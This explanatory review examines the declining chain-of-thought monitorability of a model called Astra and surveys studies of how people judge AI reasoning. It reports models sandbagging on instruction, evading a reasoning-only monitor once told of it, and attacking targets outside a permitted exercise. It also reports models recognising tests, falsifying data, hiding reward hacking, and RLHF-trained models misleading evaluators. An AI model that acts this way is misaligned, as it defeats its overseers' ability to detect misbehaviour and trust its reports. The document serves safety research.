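The first row compares reasoning of similar length because short reasoning is easier to control. At that length, GPT-5.5 had scored only 1.7%. In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters in their reasoning while solving a problem about fast-moving particles. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to comply but did not comply, while Astra complied from the first word. All three models got the right answer. A patient reader could still follow Astra's calculation, so control over the form of reasoning doesn't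 by itself hide anything. It matters because a model that can change the form of its reasoning on request might also be able to control what the reasoning reveals.

The third row shows how much Astra can do without written reasoning. AISI measured the length of competition problems by how long they take people, then estimated the length at which Astra solves half of them. Astra's estimate of 31 minutes is almost nine times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that it may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI independently found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and it has no plans to let users switch the reasoning off completely.

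In OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, nobody asks the model to hide anything, but a monitor that saw only the reasoning still did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI traced most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning, which is more often empty or nearly empty and so leaves out evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the difference mostly disappeared.

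It remained in two tests. In one, the model receives a medical question along with the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. As a result, a monitor that read only the answers did better than before on this test, while one that read only the reasoning did worse.

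Across all the tests, monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. Some of these differences mean little. For example, on a test of whether the model asks users to confirm risky steps, Astra's better score at one setting came mostly from two cases that the monitor had missed with GPT-5.6 Sol.

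OpenAI then tested what Astra could do if it tried to avoid detection. The last row of the table comes from a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. On 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, instructions to sandbag lowered Astra's accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In another test, Astra was told to attack a decoy computer system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack at first, but caught substantially fewer after OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra, although nobody had asked Astra to hide. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

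Astra failed to hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it ordinary programming work along with secret mathematics problems that took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and monitors with a full view always noticed the hidden work. This supports the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a hard enough task forces a model to think in writing. But the argument applies only to harms that require written reasoning, and the AISI figures suggest that Astra needs written reasoning for far fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

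Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also solves more problems without verbalising its reasoning than earlier Claude models did.

### What is causing the change

Pachocki gives two more reasons why OpenAI can rely less on the chain of thought, besides the mixing of reasoning with supervised tool use and messages. Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning. Both reasons match what changed most in Astra, but they don't show which developer decisions produced the change.

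OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for development decisions that affect how well models can be monitored through their written reasoning. The researchers measured how capable models are without written reasoning and how much control they have over what they write in it. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased capability without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

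They measured the quality of pretraining by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it 1/6 has a perplexity of 6. It is easy to see why this might go together with silent reasoning. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in a textbook, a model has to produce 408 without any room to work it out.

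*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports evidence of the same link: perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. Other differences between the models, such as size, could explain the correlation. But if the link is causal, silent reasoning is a by-product of making models better at almost anything, and developers can't prevent it just by not grading the chain of thought.

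Grading a model's reasoning can itself make the model less likely to mention its reward hacking. Cheng quotes an analysis in Google's safety card for Gemini 4 of a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. The run was not part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

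But grading probably doesn't explain Astra. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier OpenAI models, and was still investigating why. In March, reinforcement learning had made a small open model much less able to control its reasoning. Length may explain some of the difference. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer, and long reasoning is harder to control, but Astra's reasoning is short.

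The most public dispute is over architecture. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, also called looping, in which a model passes information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. For example, a 60-layer model that runs 40 of its layers three times passes information through 140 layers for each token, so it can take more steps before it writes anything. This would weaken the argument that long reasoning must pass through text. According to Fortune, the technique saves computing power, but part of the reasoning never appears in ordinary language.

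The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both sides had contributed to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which warned that monitorability was fragile (TNW, 2026).

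OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This denial doesn't cover Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning, which is what worried Greenblatt. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes increase this ability. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing how OpenAI built the model.

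OpenAI's discussion of possible causes in the system card doesn't mention training data. Training data is worth considering because the November study found that model-generated text can increase control. A model that has read many chains of thought might learn how to vary them. But OpenAI has published much more about what can increase control than about what did so in Astra.

### The AI Security Institute's forecast and measurements

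AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) examined three oversight tasks: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. It forecast that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. The forecast was based on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-governmental organisations.

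AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable whenever it tested a new model before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Astra tests showed such weakening. Besides the jumps in control and silent ability, AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors. People can generally understand its reasoning, but it contains more unclear phrases. AISI also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less readable late in long tasks.

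AISI didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It had little time and couldn't complete any monitorability tests in which Astra worked as an agent, the setting where monitoring matters most. Astra's control also fell sharply over longer stretches of reasoning. AISI's findings are therefore good evidence that Astra has abilities that could defeat a monitor, but much weaker evidence about how often monitors will miss something in practice.

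Astra's reasoning was still useful to AISI in a separate test. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of attempts likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed, so the attacks were not simply oversights. Someone who saw only its actions would have had trouble telling whether it had misunderstood the limits or decided to go ahead.

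But the reasoning also often raised the possibility that the whole environment was simulated. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world.

### What this does to claims of safety

OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease because other tests suggested that it behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the general pattern as a seesaw, in which models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. This is a problem because people need monitoring partly to find out whether the models are getting safer.

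In its largest comparison, OpenAI ran each model on 54,218 replayed tasks from its employees' programming work, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is harder to monitor, so missed cases might explain some of the drop. They would explain all of it only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's (34/73 is 47%). That seems unlikely for file deletions, which are visible in the model's actions, but more plausible for subtle deception, where the monitor has to work out what the model intended.

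Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found less misbehaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, partly because its testing lasted only three days. Also, in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo could discount the results for this second reason only because the possibility appeared in Astra's written reasoning. If a later model's reasoning contains fewer references to being tested, testers won't know whether the model detects fewer tests or detects them without writing it down.

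OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the worst findings about monitoring come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. This is a fair reason not to assume that Astra evades them in ordinary use. But monitoring is meant to guard against a model with bad aims, so a safety argument that relies on it has to work even if the model has them.

A company can avoid relying on a model's reasoning by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called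 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

An argument from limited capability doesn't require seeing the model's reasoning, which makes it attractive while monitoring is getting harder. But it stops working as models improve, possibly within months, and it assumes that capability tests show the most a model can do. Although OpenAI's sandbagging results are about a different company's model, and Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to, they show that a model can now do badly on purpose without revealing this in its reasoning. Developers would then need some other way to check that a low score reflects the model's full ability, such as looking at its activations or training it to do its best on the test.

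Outside reviewers raised a related objection to Google DeepMind's *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They accepted product tests as part of the evidence but held that these tests alone cannot justify deployment. A long run of good results is outcome-based justification, which is weakest for harms too rare to appear in testing and for models that recognise when they are being tested. Both reviews leave a gap that evidence about the model's reasoning could fill, but that evidence is getting harder to obtain.

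### How far developers' own reports can be trusted

Most of the evidence about Astra comes from OpenAI. The unfavourable findings are more credible because OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish bad news about its main product, but they may still be incomplete. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they play down how much monitorability has been lost.

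OpenAI also used its own models as monitors. The monitor in its standard tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so a low score could mean either that Astra's reasoning revealed little or that the monitor misinterpreted it. OpenAI's researchers found examples of both when they reviewed individual cases. On a set of impossible programming tasks, for example, the monitor sometimes judged GPT-5.6 Sol's own reasoning suspicious when the model had done nothing wrong.

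Outside testers depend on what a company lets them see. Apollo never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared how often Astra mentioned being in a test with how often GPT-5.5 did. AISI intended to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cybersecurity tests, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long tasks. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

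*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to their models' reasoning and publish four indicators. These measure whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much better monitors perform when they can read the reasoning. An audit for the paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. Without common indicators, it is hard to compare Astra with Mythos 5.2, or to tell whether one company has found a way to slow the decline.

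OpenAI has said that it won't accept further losses of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't say in the system card what that limit is.

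## Experiments on how people use an AI's reasoning

Even complete and honest reasoning is useful only if its readers can tell when it is wrong. Muralidharan and Savulescu expected experts to often spot the false claim or bad inference behind a wrong answer. Researchers have tested ideas like this by showing people an AI's answers with and without reasons, and counting how many right and wrong answers people accept.

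### More trust and better-placed trust

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting an AI's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each judge the same 100 answers, 80 of which are right. Ann sees only the answers, while Ben and Carla also see the AI's reasoning, each in a different format.

| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct judgments (of 100) |
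|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 48 (60%) | 8 (40%) | 60 |
| Ben | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
| Carla | 64 (80%) | 2 (10%) | 82 |

Ben does better than Ann, but only because he accepts more answers, both right and wrong, and most of the answers are right. If half of the answers had been wrong, he and Ann would both have scored 60. Only Carla has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading anything would score 80 and beat both Ann and Ben. So a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that reasoning helped people judge the answers.

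### Explanations and team accuracy

Early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the team, so anything that made people defer more would have helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI about as accurate as the participants on three sets of tasks. The AI's advice improved the participants' accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

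*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a theory for such results, which is that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI says that 8,633 isn't a prime number, the explanation "89 × 97" lets anyone with a calculator confirm it. But if an AI says that a scan shows cancer and highlights the area it relied on, a patient still can't tell whether that area is cancerous. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks are more like the scan, and that no method of explanation will change this.

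They also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. A physician who defers to a more accurate AI and gets a wrong diagnosis has relied on it badly by the first standard, but deferring may still have been the best strategy available.

Teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new experiments and add them to the analysis, puts the shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals overlap, so the shortfall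 hasn't clearly grown. Both averages cover many kinds of collaboration, not just reading an AI's reasoning. The comparison is demanding, because people often don't know beforehand whether they or the AI will do better.

### When readers can't check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high school graduates questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

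| What the group saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so it widened the gap as much as the two-sided arguments did. This result is more favorable to reasoning than their conclusion that it persuades people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only the two-sided arguments truly help. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the drop from 54% to 47% could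 easily be chance. The clearest result is that participants accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

Participants were also poor judges of which explanations to trust. They rated the model's own reasoning least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, and the one-sided argument most helpful, although a different model had written that argument after the answer was given. Participants judged 87% of answers to be right when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

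*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers to factual questions, whether the answers were right or wrong, according to Palod and colleagues' summary. Sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers, perhaps because they give readers something to check.

Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to neglect what they know and the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. In the second half of the experiment, they also received a rating of the candidate's personality and were told that the AI didn't have it. Participants who saw no reasoning then agreed with the AI 77.3%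 of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw long reasoning.

The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, by 16.2 with brief reasoning and by 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of this difference may be because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half. The effect is small, but it matters for any argument that weighs considerations against each other. An AI can't mention a fact it never received, and a fluent argument from the other facts makes the missing one easier to overlook. A physician like Susan, who knows how much shared meals matter to her patient, could overlook that fact when she reads an AI's argument that omits it.

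### When readers can check the steps

People do much better at checking short solutions to school mathematics problems. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 participants to check ten solutions each and say which step, if any, was wrong. With ordinary written reasoning, participants detected 73.5% of the errors and took about 65 seconds per solution. With an interactive diagram that linked each number to the numbers it came from, they detected 85.6% and took 58 seconds. Nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so these rates are little evidence of how often people would reject a sound solution.

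Adding structure to an AI's reasoning doesn't always help people evaluate it. Lim, Shin and Hong planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning and showed it to 50 participants in six formats (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 2026). With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound solutions. With the format they liked best, in which the model states a plan and then carries it out, they located the error 57.1% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound solutions. When the problem was split into smaller questions, which resembles Ought's advice, the figures were 90.5% and 20.8%.

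These figures are rough. Each participant checked only one problem for errors, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments. Participants also saw their problem in all six formats, so someone who worked out the right calculation in one format could use it in the next. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a format by asking people which one they prefer.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a positive result from an experiment in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. A language model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the explanations were mostly right, the volunteers could have made both gains simply by believing them, as Ben did.

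People may be able to assess a model's reasoning as an argument, for example by finding a false step, and still badly misread how the model used its steps. In an experiment reported in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's reasoning and tried to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a substantial majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time.

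### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also try to make the reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only right answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that hired readers with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

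They then trained the large model (the prover) against a small one (the verifier), which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it.

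Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that batch. In the helpful role, the reward is

*V*′ if the solution is right and −*V*′ if it is wrong, when *V*′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise.

The sneaky role reverses the first two signs, so a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average lowers the helpful prover's reward by 0.8 and raises the sneaky prover's by 0.8. In one sneaky solution, 1,150 square feet of wall divided by 400 square feet per gallon comes to 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the answer is four gallons of paint instead of three. Training on such examples makes the verifier harder to fool, and the helpful prover then has to write solutions that this stricter verifier will accept.

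Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 hired readers. Over the rounds of training, the readers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often right. However, only about 60% were right on the researchers' benchmark, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

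People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, which suggests that what fools a small model can also fool a person. The evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten readers, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become practised or tired.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax came from using one text both to solve a problem and to explain the solution, and suggested giving these tasks to separate models. Kim and Lee (2026) did this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The solver got 57.0% of problems right, and after a "translator" had rewritten its solutions, 56.9% were right. Kim and Lee's version of the original method got 22.3% right. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

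Grading the solver's own reasoning could teach it to hide things, and this arrangement also avoids that. But it gives readers only an argument for the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so a faithful translation can use entirely different reasoning from the solver's.

### Training a model to win approval

Many developers train models on human approval, using a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to reject. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

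In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The model was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests. This stood in for human approval, because the students tended to write simple tests themselves.

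Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often. The share of wrong answers about the passages that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators were also fully confident in more of the wrong answers about the passages after training. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

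In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed that the training had serious flaws. The code cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and the reward model never received the passage at all. The model could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. The gaming was also absent when they kept the newer model but restored the cuts, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

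They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human evaluators. Their criticism doesn't challenge the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such models. The risk is probably greatest when the people or programs giving the reward can't tell what is true, as with Ought's long-range questions.

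*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect. Training on feedback raised the share of top-rated responses by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. This result doesn't measure how many people the text misled.

### Long reasoning and expert readers

The solutions people checked well were very short. Zhou and colleagues' problems had four to seven steps, and Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged fewer than four. At Zhou and colleagues' pace of about 12 seconds per step, an argument with 1,000 steps would take more than three hours to read, even if the later steps were as easy as the first. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found in four user studies that people rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning easier to understand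 than the raw text, but a summary can leave out the false step. AI judges given the full text can also miss errors, as the jury did when it accepted the mistaken analysis of null characters.

Experts may do better than hired participants, but there is less evidence about them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the reasoning and treatment plans of several AI systems. They ranked the plan from OpenAI's o3 first in 153 of the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, and in 1 of the 50 where they rejected its reasoning. So the reasoning, or something correlated with it, affected their rankings. They still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones. Chen and colleagues point out that expertise could help or hurt, since experts are more confident in their own knowledge but may also be swayed by their field's jargon.

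Short experiments can't show how well people could check reasoning under good conditions. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, readers had 45 seconds and no calculator or scratch paper. A mathematician studying a proof can take months, consult colleagues and test each step with software. People who use the same model every day may learn where it tends to fail, or may stop looking for errors. A single session with answers from an unfamiliar model can't show either effect.

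The share of wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment, one half, also differs from ordinary use. Participants accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. If people accepted answers at those rates when reading the reasoning of a model that is right 95% of the time, about 96% of the answers they accepted would be right, hardly better than the 95% from accepting everything. They would also reject a quarter of the right answers.
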